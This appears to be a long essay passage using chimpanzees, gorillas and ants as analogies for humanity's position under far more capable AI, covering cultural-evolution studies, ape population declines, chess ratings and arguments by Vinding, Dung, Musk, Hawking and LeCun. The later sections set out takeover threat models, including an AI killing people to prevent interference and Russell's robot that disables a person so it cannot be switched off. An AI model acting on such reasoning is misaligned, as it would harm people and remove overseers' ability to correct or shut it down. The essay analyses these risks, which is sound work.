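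He also denies that future AI will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who responded to a comparison with goldfish by writing that they don't understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension, whereas humans have whole sciences of mind. The writer Ramez Naam imagines an extreme case in which our descendants have turned the whole solar system into a computer. Naam says we can already calculate how much computing it could do in the sun's lifetime, and can use game theory to understand something about the competition inside it.

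Chimpanzees have no comparable understanding of us, which is a real difference between their position and ours. But general understanding doesn't give people control over particular events. Dung understands chess, for example, and would still lose to Carlsen. People can also fully understand a decision and have no influence on it, as often happens to workers when a factory closes. Understanding does give them a chance to see the decision coming, to object and to write rules in advance.

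### Humans without their inheritance

*Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. In a comment on the online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a reader quotes David Chapman's *Better without AI*, which argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the huge gains in power since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from greater innate intelligence. If human brains stayed much the same during this growth in power, changes in the brain can't explain it.

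The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the best-known case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Part of his evidence comes from European explorers stranded in places where local people lived well. In 1861 the last three members of an expedition across Australia ran short of food at Cooper Creek. Robert Burke and William Wills died there, while John King survived because the local Yandruwandha people took him in. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha, but they did not know what to eat there or how to prepare it.

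Whole populations can lose knowledge too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Tasmania, where people stopped making some complex tools. Henrich attributes this to changes in population, since a small or isolated group has fewer skilled people to learn from and loses techniques more easily. On this account, a society can become less capable without its members becoming less intelligent. The encyclopedia also describes the reverse process, in which many minds together produce things that no one person could have invented, such as the smartphone or the standard model of particle physics.

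Brains still matter. Chapman overstates his case, because early humans already depended on techniques such as cooking and grinding, which they had to learn from each other. A reader in the same discussion summarises Henrich as arguing that prepared food allowed humans to evolve smaller stomachs and bigger brains, which could absorb more culture. Brains and culture therefore helped to produce each other, and humans still need both. Learning physics, for instance, requires mental abilities that chimpanzees lack and knowledge that a human growing up alone would not discover.

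### Apes and two-year-olds on the same tests

If human brains differ from ape brains mainly in their capacity for culture, the difference should appear early in life and chiefly in social tasks. If humans simply have more general intelligence, they should do better at everything. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each spent three to five hours on the same 16 tasks. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or choosing the larger of two quantities. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

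| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and did about twice as well on social ones. The largest gap was in learning from a demonstration, an ability a species needs to inherit knowledge. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children use them to acquire most of their other skills.

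Their results leave some room for another explanation. The children also did better than the apes at three tasks that required them to understand physical causes without handling a tool. The researchers acknowledge that humans may have a more general talent for grasping hidden causes, including other people's intentions. People also designed and ran the tests, though the researchers found no sign that this put the apes at a disadvantage. Finally, the children were only two and a half, and human brains go on developing for many years after that, so we can't infer from a tie at that age how much of an adult's advantage comes from later growth and how much from teaching.

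Vinding adds that chimpanzees are better than humans at working memory, which holds information briefly while we use it. This claim goes back to Inoue and Matsuzawa's *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007). They taught chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and the animal had to touch the squares in numerical order. The shortest time is too brief for the eyes to explore the screen. Nine university students got worse as the time shrank, but a young chimpanzee called Ayumu did not, and he beat all of them.

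Ayumu had practised a great deal and the students had not, so the comparison between them was unfair. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) trained two people, who then matched Ayumu's accuracy of about 79 per cent when the numerals were shown for the shortest time. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students, who did substantially better than Ayumu. The economist Jason Collins had watched videos of Ayumu and written a blog post called *Chimps 1, Humans 0*. He later published a correction, *Humans 1, Chimps 0*.

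Later work may even favour humans. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed the experiments and estimated that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, against about seven for adult humans. The figure of two isn't a simple measurement, since Read first inferred it from the way chimpanzees crack nuts. *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, published in The Conversation, reported that the best chimpanzees in a search among boxes remembered at least four items, and one remembered more than seven. Vinding's argument can still hold without the example of Ayumu. But if Read and colleagues are right, a larger working memory may be part of what allowed people to carry out long procedures and pass them on, which would make the brain part of the explanation.

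### Chimpanzees that build on what others know

Many animals learn from others, but far fewer improve on what they learn. To find out why, Dean, Kendal and colleagues built a three-stage puzzle box for *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012). Sliding a door gave access to a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for chimpanzees, and increasingly attractive stickers for children.

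One of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage of the puzzle box within 30 hours. No capuchin monkey reached it in 53 hours. Of 35 children aged three and four, working in small groups, 15 reached it within two and a half hours. The children told each other what to press, copied each other and gave away 215 of the rewards they had won. Every child who reached the last stage had received some help of this kind. The chimpanzees and capuchins never voluntarily gave away a reward, and watching a trained chimpanzee solve the box did little to help other chimpanzees solve it.

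A later experiment weakened the conclusion that the children needed this help. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to 35 children, who each worked alone for up to 20 minutes. Nine solved all three stages. Children in groups had done better on average, but the difference in how many reached the last stage was small enough to be due to chance. Being in a group may have helped mostly by getting children started, since 19 of the children working alone never solved the first stage, compared with 8 of those in groups.

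Whether the puzzle box tested cumulative culture therefore depends on the definition. Some researchers require only that a practice improve as people or animals pass it on. Others also require that no individual could have invented the result from scratch. Unlike a bow and arrow, the solution to the puzzle box does not meet this stricter requirement.

Chimpanzees have since done better than Vinding's zero would suggest. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) studied 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get food from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, drop the ball in and push the drawer back. None of them worked this out in three months, though thieves later took most of the video from this period, so the finding relies partly on what the researchers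 saw. The team then trained one female in each of the two groups. After watching the task done at least nine times, 14 others learned it, while another chimpanzee watched 406 times and never did.

Learning skills that one couldn't have invented makes improvement over generations possible, but it doesn't show that chimpanzees' skills have improved. Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues looked for evidence of such improvement in the wild in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*. According to Scientific American's *Chimps Share Knowledge like Humans Do, Spurring Innovation*, they used genetic data from 240 chimpanzees in 35 communities to reconstruct past migration, and compared it with a map of 15 ways of getting food. Migration was linked to the most complex methods, such as using a series of different tools to break into a bees'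 nest and mop up the honey, but not to the simplest. Young females move between communities, and they seem to have brought techniques that the new group then combined with its own. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers claim only a few instances of cumulative culture, which they call "incipient".

Chimpanzees also learn more from each other in everyday life than researchers used to record. For *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous*, Slania, Gómez-Muñoz and colleagues (2026) followed 28 chimpanzees in Uganda for about 1,100 hours, in a community that doesn't use stick tools. Young chimpanzees watched at close range as older ones groomed and fed, and watched most closely when the food was rare or hard to process. Copying how a mother eats a fruit preserves the skill but doesn't necessarily improve it.

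If chimpanzees have some cumulative culture, something else must explain the size of the gap between them and humans. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) propose that animal cultures can accumulate changes but eventually reach a limit, while human culture has no such limit. Leafcutter ants, for example, have handed down their fungus for millions of years, long enough for it to differ genetically from wild fungus, but they have never developed anything like the range of human farming. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan suggests this is because other animals may have trouble imagining a sequence of smaller goals, each with its own steps, like the one involved in making his sons' breakfast.

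Under this proposal, the step from no cumulative culture to some was smaller than Vinding thought, and chimpanzees may have taken part of it. The step from limited to open-ended culture could still be unrepeatable, because a culture that can accumulate indefinitely has no further limit of that kind to overcome. But in Morgan's account, a cognitive ability removed the limit, so the cultural explanation still depends on the brain.

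### How far above the best human is there to go?

People sometimes imagine intelligence as a line with rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, an average person at 98, Einstein at 100 and future AI hundreds of points further on. Vinding tests this picture with chess, where Elo ratings provide a good measure of skill. A beginner has a rating of about 300, an "expert" has between 2000 and 2199, and the human record is Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would earn about 3600. If so, the gap between a beginner and the best human is more than three times the gap between the best human and perfection. Computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to progress from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997.

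The ratings predict results by a simple formula. If *D* is the difference between two players' ratings, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of 700 points, 10^(700/400) is about 56, so the weaker player can expect 1/57 of a point, or about 1.7 per cent. In a hundred games that might mean three or four draws and no wins.

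| Weaker player | Stronger player | Gap | Expected score of the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (300) | Carlsen (2882) | 2,582 | about 1 in 2.9 million |
| Expert (2100) | Carlsen (2882) | 782 | 1.1% |
| Carlsen (2882) | Perfect play, if 3600 | 718 | 1.6% |
| Carlsen (2882) | Perfect play, if 4000 | 1,118 | 0.16% |

Every 400 points on this scale makes the weaker player's odds ten times worse. But the result of a game can't get worse than a loss, and a gap of a few hundred points is enough to make a loss nearly certain. Carlsen would be vastly better than a beginner at resisting a perfect machine, but he would still lose. The stronger player's advantage grows over a match. If we ignore draws, somebody with a 1.7 per cent chance of winning each game has about six chances in a billion of winning at least six games out of ten.

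The ceiling of 3600 is probably too low. The Computer Chess Rating Lists, an amateur project that plays programs against each other, have rated versions of Stockfish above it. Those ratings come from games between programs, so they aren't strictly comparable with Carlsen's. Vinding's point about distances would still hold with a much higher ceiling, because perfect play would need a rating of nearly 5,500 to be as far above Carlsen as he is above a beginner. A higher ceiling would also lower Carlsen's chances against a perfect player.

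Vinding's chess example is therefore good evidence that the range of human ability is wide, and that machines may take a long time to cross it. But it gives no reason for optimism about what happens afterwards. Humans have kept control of chess, which is reassuring in a different way, though Vinding doesn't mention it. Programs have been stronger than the best humans for more than twenty years, and people still decide the rules, run the tournaments and ban players from consulting the programs. Humans have kept this control because the programs have no goals outside the game and no way of acting there.

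### AI as an heir to human culture

Those who make the main reply to Vinding accept almost all of his argument, but say that AI doesn't have to repeat the step from zero to one because developers train it on what humans have written. Readers responding to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* developed this reply. One noted that no human could read more than a fraction of the text used to train a language model. Another noted that training a human expert takes 20 or 30 years, whereas a trained AI system can be copied in seconds or minutes, and that what one copy works out could reach other fields without a delay of decades.

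The same discussion contains a good thought experiment about how much AI owes to culture. Suppose somebody in 1950 had the computers and code needed to train a modern language model. Without the internet's text, the model might not have been able to do much. This supports Vinding's view that intelligence needs accumulated culture, but that culture now exists, and AI companies already use it.

How much of human culture AI has inherited is disputed. In February 2026 The Conversation published an article arguing that human intelligence is social, bodily and collective, so comparing AI with individual people is a mistake. It noted that about 80 per cent of online content is in just ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Much practical knowledge has never been written down, so a system that had read everything on the internet might still lack the knowledge needed to survive at Cooper Creek.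 The article also claimed that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate, but developers were already running systems in which several AI agents divide up a task and check each other's work.

Mathematics is a good test of both sides because it is among the most cumulative human activities. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which catalogues the basic building blocks of symmetry, is about 15,000 pages long. About a hundred mathematicians wrote it in hundreds of papers over several decades. An AI system can learn from work like this without repeating it.

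AI systems have also added to accumulated culture. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system in which language models write programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best become the starting point for the next round. The system found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. The Navier–Stokes solution that Alexander reports is a much larger result.

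These results support Vinding's view of how knowledge grows. AlphaEvolve relied on models trained on human writing, and each round built on the best results of the previous one. Humans can also still follow and check at least some of what AI discovers, which no chimpanzee has ever done with human discoveries. For example, anyone who knows the algebra can check the method with 48 multiplications by working through its terms.

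Dependence on culture need not keep AI slow. Human culture took millennia to accumulate partly because people die, learn slowly and can talk to only a few others at a time, and none of these limits applies to AI in the same way. Mathematics is the easiest field for AI to build on, because nearly all of it is written down, a computer can check the answers, and nobody has to wait for a crop to grow or a patient to recover. Progress may be much slower in medicine or engineering, where people must test ideas in the physical world.

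People chose the problems that AlphaEvolve worked on and wrote the tests that scored its answers, so being better at mathematics did not give it a say over the field. Whoever sets the problem and the test decides what counts as progress, even if the solver is much better at finding solutions.

### What the cultural explanation changes

The cultural explanation mostly changes how a transfer of power would happen. If humans became dominant because many people shared and improved what they knew, the ape comparison gives little support to the idea of a single isolated machine taking control of the world through its intelligence. It points instead to large numbers of AI systems that learn from human culture, add to it and share their discoveries, within companies and institutions that people have set up. Vinding is right that anyone who worries only about the single machine will pay too little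 attention to institutions.

Vinding argues that because human culture grew slowly, a sudden leap by one AI system is unlikely, and he may be right about one system. The inference is much weaker for many systems that start with everything humans have written and can work through the night. A reader in the *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* discussion imagined waking for only one day each month while everyone else carried on as usual. That person would have the same brain as everyone else and could read any book, but would soon be overwhelmed by the changes.

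The cultural explanation can't settle whether humans will lose their say. It removes one reason to expect the loss, since it implies that greater individual intelligence doesn't guarantee control. But chimpanzees were no better off for losing out to a culture instead of a brain. They were harmed because they couldn't take part in that culture. They couldn't learn what the loggers knew, argue with them or make themselves needed. Humans can take part in a culture that includes AI, and at present they direct it. They would keep their say if they could still check what AI systems add and refuse to act on it, and if the people and systems making decisions had to take notice of those refusals.

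## Chimpanzees today: surviving without deciding

Wild chimpanzees live in 21 African countries, across a range of more than 2.6 million square kilometres. All 21 countries forbid people to kill or capture them, but their numbers are still falling in most places. Chimpanzees had no part in writing those laws and cannot get anyone to enforce them.

### How many apes are left

Apes are hard to see in thick forest, so surveyors mostly count their nests. Every chimpanzee or gorilla past infancy builds a new nest each night. Survey teams walk set lines through the forest and estimate the number of animals from how many nests they see, how fast apes build nests, and how fast the nests decay. The method leaves out infants and often gives wide margins of error.

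Most of the figures below come from CITES's *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2018), a status report for the treaty on wildlife trade. *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees* (Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues, 2018) estimated the numbers of central chimpanzees and western lowland gorillas from surveys at 59 sites. The western chimpanzee figure is from Mongabay's *Western chimp numbers revised up to 53000 but development threats loom* (2019), and the ranges for Grauer's and mountain gorillas are from a 2024 compilation, *Ape Population Abundance Estimates*.

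| Subspecies | Estimated number | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern chimpanzee | 181,000–256,000 | Down 22–45% in eastern DR Congo, 1994–2015 |
| Central chimpanzee | about 129,000 | No significant change found, 2005–13 |
| Western chimpanzee | about 53,000 | Down 80%, 1990–2014 |
| Nigeria–Cameroon chimpanzee | 4,400–9,300 | Likely to fall 50–80% between the mid-1980s and 2060 |
| Western lowland gorilla | about 362,000 | Down 19%, 2005–13 |
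| Grauer's gorilla | 5,000–10,000 | Down steeply since the mid-1990s |
| Mountain gorilla | 800–1,500 | Growing |
| Cross River gorilla | fewer than 250 adults | Unknown |

Estimates of chimpanzee numbers add up to around 400,000, or about one chimpanzee for every 20,000 people. *Human-Borne Pathogens*, a review of diseases that apes catch from humans, estimates that there were around a million at the start of the twentieth century, though nobody was surveying chimpanzee nests then.

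The steepest measured fall among chimpanzees is in West Africa. Kühl, Sop and colleagues (2017), in *The Critically Endangered western chimpanzee declines by 80%*, compared nest counts from two years at each of 20 sites and found a significant drop at 12 of them. Across all the sites, the population fell by between 6 and 7 per cent a year. At 6.5 per cent a year, that removed about four-fifths of the animals over 24 years (0.935^24 ≈ 0.2). At Duékoué, a forest reserve in Côte d'Ivoire, surveyors estimated 356 chimpanzees in 1990 and none in 2007. Many of the sites are in Côte d'Ivoire, where the losses were especially heavy, so the fall in other countries may have been smaller.

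After this study, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which grades species by their risk of extinction, moved the western chimpanzee to its highest category for animals still living in the wild. Two years later, a new analysis raised the estimated number of western chimpanzees from about 35,000 to nearly 53,000. The number rose because the estimate improved, not because the population recovered. Kühl and colleagues had compared the same places over time, so a higher total doesn't contradict the decline they found.

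Other estimates have also been revised, in both directions. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* estimated that 3,800 Grauer's gorillas remained in eastern Congo, down 77 per cent from 16,900 before the civil war. If the pre-war figure and the newer range of 5,000 to 10,000 are both right, the loss was between about 40 and 70 per cent. In Tanzania, the IUCN's 2016 assessment described the chimpanzees of the Greater Mahale area as apparently stable, but *Spatio‐temporal changes in chimpanzee density and abundance in the Greater Mahale Ecosystem* found them declining by 2.41 per cent a year.

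### Hunting, farming and disease

Nobody can say how much of this loss is due to hunting, forest loss or disease. The CITES report lists all three as threats to nearly every African ape and states that they cannot be compared quantitatively. The causes also overlap. When a logging company cuts a road into a forest that once took several days to reach on foot, hunters drive in along it and traders use it to send the meat to town, so logging and hunting both contribute to the chimpanzee deaths that follow.

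In *Pan troglodytes*, their IUCN assessment, Humle, Maisels and colleagues (2016) call poaching the greatest threat to most chimpanzees and rank disease second for central chimpanzees. Forest loss is worst in West Africa, which had lost more than 80 per cent of its original forest by the early 2000s, while Central Africa was losing only about 0.14 per cent a year. Ape populations recover slowly from any of these threats. A female chimpanzee usually has one infant at a time, waits about five to seven years before the next if the first survives, and loses most of her young in infancy.

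People harm some chimpanzees deliberately. Hunters shoot them for meat, mostly when they come across them, though some seek them out because a chimpanzee yields more meat than a small antelope. Farmers sometimes kill chimpanzees that raid their crops, occasionally with poison. When hunters kill a mother, her infant may become a pet. These people intend to kill or capture particular animals, but none of them needs chimpanzees to die out, and hunters would presumably prefer them to be plentiful.

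Much of the remaining harm to chimpanzees is a side effect of people pursuing something else. Farmers clear forest to grow food. Loggers take out the mature trees whose fruit chimpanzees eat, and open-pit mines remove the forest altogether. Wire snares set for other animals kill or maim chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also catch many human diseases, and infection is the main cause of death in several communities that have grown used to people. Even researchers and tourists who like apes can infect them if nobody manages the visits carefully.

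Other losses come from neglect, as governments have passed laws to protect apes but done little to enforce them. In the region that Strindberg and colleagues surveyed, guards protect only about 23 per cent of the apes' range, and roughly two-thirds of the chimpanzees live in areas without guards. Guards seem to make a large difference. Gorillas were scarcer closer to roads in unguarded areas, but slightly more common closer to roads in guarded ones. Part of this could be because conservation groups post guards where there are already many apes, but that would not easily explain why the effect of roads reverses.

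Ebola doesn't fit any of these categories well. Since the early 1990s it has reached about 14 per cent of the central chimpanzee's range and caused massive die-offs, including in forest that was largely intact. Nobody intended those deaths, and the virus can spread among apes without human help. Apes still depend on people here, since only people could develop a vaccine and find a safe way to deliver it.

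Writers who use the apes to show that a powerful group can do harm without hostility are therefore only partly right. Much of the killing is intentional, but it isn't part of a plan against the species. Nor does any single decision-maker act for all of humanity. Kühl and colleagues list poverty and civil conflict among the reasons for the decline, and during the war in eastern Congo armed groups in mining camps lived partly on gorilla meat. A hungry miner has very little influence over civilisation, but he can still decide what happens to a gorilla. If AI systems came to make most decisions in a similarly scattered way, humans could lose their say even if no single system had that as its goal.

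By older estimates, about half of all western chimpanzees live in the Fouta Djallon highlands of Guinea. Many of the farmers there are Fulani, who by tradition neither eat nor kill chimpanzees. Further east, Strindberg and colleagues found that a local taboo on eating chimpanzees was the best single predictor of how many there were. But the Fouta Djallon also holds the world's largest deposits of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and mining companies are likely to dig up much of the chimpanzees' habitat. The chimpanzees there have survived partly because of a human custom, and their future depends partly on human demand for aluminium.

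### Why mountain gorillas recovered

Mountain gorillas are the only great apes whose numbers are rising. They live in two small areas: the Virunga volcanoes, where Congo, Rwanda and Uganda meet, and the Bwindi forest in Uganda. By 1981 only about 250 remained in the Virungas. The population there grew by 3.7 per cent a year between 2003 and 2010, and the most recent count in the 2024 compilation was above 500.

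People brought this about. Rangers patrol the parks, vets treat sick and injured gorillas, and researchers and tourists give the region reasons to keep the animals alive. Jessi Junker, who led the IUCN's first assessment of how far eastern gorillas have recovered, told Senckenberg, the German natural history institute where she works, that conservation had made "the difference between survival and extinction in some regions". People also set the standard for a successful recovery. According to the Jane Goodall Institute, which contributed to the assessment, the assessors divided the gorillas' historical range into units and gave each a recovery score.

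Mountain gorillas are the most attractive example of apes living without a say, with bodyguards, medical care and a rising population. But they could not have asked for this help, and they couldn't prevent people from ending it. Farms surround their forests, so the growing population has little room to spread, and only people could give it more land. Western chimpanzees have no less influence over human decisions, yet their numbers fell by four-fifths in 24 years. The two groups fared so differently because of what people wanted and were willing to pay for.

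### Musk's opposite lessons

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and helped found OpenAI, has used apes both to frighten people and to reassure them. Axios' *Elon Musk* covers a 2018 television interview in which he said that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed them into very small habitats. He said that even the jungles where apes still live are "sort of like big cages", and that this was "one possible outcome for us". He proposed joining human brains to computers as a way to escape it.

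This description fits mountain gorillas better than chimpanzees, whose range is still enormous. People also did not drive most of Central Africa's apes into the forests where they now live. Until the mid-1990s much of the region had no roads, so the apes there were hard to reach. Since then governments have assigned almost all of the unprotected dry-land forest in the central chimpanzee's range to logging companies.

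On Joe Rogan's podcast, Musk argued more hopefully that since people haven't eliminated chimpanzees, AI need not eliminate people. In July 2026 The Economist asked him whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years' time. *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of the interview, gives his answer as "I think it is unlikely". That answer is ambiguous, but he added that it was hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge of something far more intelligent. The Indian Express also took him to mean that humans would probably lose control. He still said that the most likely outcome was an "age of amazing abundance", and that even if there were a button to stop AI, perhaps nobody should press it. When the interviewer reminded him that he had once put the chance of robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, he replied that the risk was "not zero".

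Musk went further in a conversation with the writer Walter Isaacson for the programme *The Builders*, recorded in August 2026 and broadcast in October. According to *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), he said it was hard to imagine people controlling digital intelligence a million times greater than all biological intelligence. But he added that such an AI might have little interest in controlling us, just as people don't usually go into the forest to interfere with chimpanzees. He hoped developers would make AI curious and truthful, because a curious AI might prefer to see humanity continue and spread to other planets.

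These remarks don't contradict each other. In 2018 Musk stressed that chimpanzees have lost much of their habitat, and by 2026 he was stressing that they still exist. In both of his 2026 interviews he also pointed out that they are not in charge. He accepts that humans will probably lose their say and disputes only how bad that would be.

### Would AI leave us in the forest?

People generally cut down the forests where chimpanzees live, build roads through them and hunt in what remains. Chimpanzees have already disappeared from Benin, Burkina Faso and Togo, and *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* reports that more than 10 per cent of western chimpanzees live in areas set aside for large infrastructure projects. A species can survive losses that are catastrophic for its members. If the human population fell by the same proportion as the western chimpanzee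 population, AI would not have eliminated humanity, but only about 1.6 billion of today's 8 billion people would be left.

Apes have survived human power in two main ways. Some live where people value them enough to protect them, as in the Virungas, or have a custom against killing them. Others live in places that people had no use for or could not easily reach. Humans could not rely much on the second kind of safety, because we live on the farmland, beside the rivers and near the power stations, and already use the land, water and electricity that an AI system might need. The hopeful reading therefore depends mostly on AI valuing humans at least as much as people value apes and, going by the western chimpanzee, a good deal more.

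*Are We Their Chimps?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a reason to think that an AI might want to preserve humans. Its author expects a sufficiently capable AI, trained on a broad record of human knowledge, to identify with humans. It would share memories with us and see us as its forerunners, much as people feel some kinship with chimpanzees. If it also wanted to preserve itself, it would then want to preserve us. The author thinks developers could steer towards this outcome, but does not claim that it would happen automatically.

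One reader replied that chimpanzees have few rights. The author pointed to Jane Goodall, who spent her life working on their behalf. Another reader doubted that Goodall did this because she was especially intelligent, since the best mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists. The author answered that people have limited attention and must choose what to care about, while a superintelligence could care about many more things. The reply was that attention isn't the problem, because people care far more about other things than about chimpanzees and would happily trade away chimpanzees' welfare, numbers and freedom to run their own lives to get those things.

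The second reader's argument is stronger. Limited attention may explain why few people think about chimpanzees, but it doesn't explain the mines in Guinea, where conservationists have published the chimpanzees' location and the companies can look it up. A mind with unlimited attention would know exactly what a mine would do to the animals and might still want the bauxite. A point close to the author's does hold, though. Poverty drives some of the hunting, and people who have plenty to eat can more easily leave apes alone. A very rich AI civilisation might likewise find it easy to be generous, depending on what it would have to give up to spare us. But wealth leads to generosity only in those who already have some wish to be kind, and rising demand for timber and minerals from richer consumers has been one of the causes of the apes' decline.

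The same reader objected that chimpanzees didn't build us, and saw little reason to expect a superintelligence's psychology to resemble ours. The author partly agreed, but noted that humans share 98 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees and asked how much of an AI's training data and design would come from humans. If the share is large, developers may have a better chance of passing human sympathies on to AI than evolution gave apes of passing theirs on to us. But apes already live subject to human sympathies. Another reader pointed out that humans already identify with one another, yet it is still unclear whether they will act together to preserve humanity.

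As the author conceded, Goodall could advocate for chimpanzees but could not secure their rights permanently and everywhere. Similarly, people who had lost their say might find some AI systems on their side, but those systems might still lose out to others that had a use for the land.

### Why Dung expects extinction instead

Dung thinks that if misaligned AI takes over, people are more likely to die out than to live on as chimpanzees do, and he gives three reasons. An AI pursuing almost any large goal would have a use for the resources people need to live, including space. Killing everyone would be a simple and effective way to stop people from interfering. And once AI no longer depended on human labour, it would have no obvious reason to keep powerless people alive.

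The first reason has a close parallel among the apes, since farms and mines have already taken much of their land. The second has almost no parallel. Although chimpanzees raid crops and occasionally hurt people, they can't threaten human control, so nobody has had to get rid of them to feel secure. Humans could threaten an AI's control by cutting the power to a data centre or building a rival AI, which would give it a reason to get rid of us. In this respect, a takeover would leave us in more danger than chimpanzees are in.

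People's treatment of apes does provide an answer to the third reason. People need no labour from gorillas but still protect some of them, out of sympathy, scientific interest and a wish to see them. Musk's hope for a curious AI relies on a similar motive. But curiosity is weak protection for a whole population, because scientists could learn a great deal about gorillas from a few hundred animals. An AI that found humans interesting might likewise keep only a small number of us, or only our records.

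Dung's reasons are most convincing for an AI that pursues a fixed set of goals as efficiently as it can. He admits that AI systems might instead have a jumble of competing motives, as people do, and that we couldn't then straightforwardly infer that they would seek power on a massive scale. Such an AI might take control and still leave people some territory, much as governments have set aside parks for gorillas. Dung replies that its motives would be very hard to predict and might not include any concern for human welfare.

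Humans would end up like chimpanzees only if AI had goals ambitious enough to make it take decisions out of our hands, but did not wipe us out, either because it cared about us a little or because it wanted too little of what we live on. People have roughly this mix of motives towards apes. They acquired it through evolution and culture, and an AI would have it only if its training happened to produce something similar.

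## Ants in the way of a dam: harm without hostility

In October 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions from Reddit users. A teacher of artificial intelligence asked him about students who had picked up the idea of "evil AI" from the media. Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence" (reprinted in Tegmark, 2015, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). He asked the teacher to imagine running a hydroelectric project. The teacher probably doesn't hate ants or step on them out of spite, Hawking wrote, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants".

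Hawking specified that the project was for green energy. Most people would approve of the engineer's goal, and the ants drown anyway.

In a TED talk the following year, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris pointed out that people sometimes take the trouble to step over ants on the pavement. But when ants seriously conflict with one of our goals, such as putting up a building, "we annihilate them without a qualm". Elon Musk's version, in the 2018 documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, puts an anthill in the way of a road instead of a dam. GearBrain's *Elon Musk is warning about AI. Again* quotes him as saying that if humanity were in the way of an AI's goal, the AI would destroy it "as a matter of course, without even thinking about it". When an interviewer later reminded him of the anthill, he called it a risk and not a prediction.

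Much of the apes' decline is also a side effect, but people compete with chimpanzees for crops and kill some on purpose. Hawking's engineer, by contrast, may never learn the anthill exists. The ants aren't rivals, nobody dislikes them, and they play no part in the plan. Like the mountain gorillas, they would have no say even if the engineer decided to spare them.

### Zador and LeCun on the drive to dominate

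In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer then at Facebook, argued that a machine wouldn't want to take over. They think we confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors, often violent primates whose intelligence helped them win rank. In their view, intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply them. Animals want to survive because natural selection gave them that desire, and AI hasn't gone through natural selection.

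Zador and LeCun offer other clever animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. They suggest that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. LeCun's confidence doesn't depend on AI staying weak. He tells James Manyika of Google in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain.

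This is a good objection to the view that AI will behave like an ambitious ape. It doesn't apply to the ant comparison, because engineers who flood a valley aren't trying to establish rank over ants. The ant comparison requires that a project reach the place where the weaker party lives, and that the people or machines running it care too little to move it elsewhere. Hawking had said something similar in 2015 to a biologist who raised the same objection. He agreed that a designed AI could in principle have any goals, but he thought instrumental convergence, an idea he credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, could still lead a very intelligent AI to take resources from humans.

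*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces replies to LeCun's post about the article. In one, Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a chance *p* that a person nearby will switch it off first. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it has a button that disables the person, pressing it raises the expected reward to 1. Pressing the button is better however small *p* is, even though nobody gave the robot any hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

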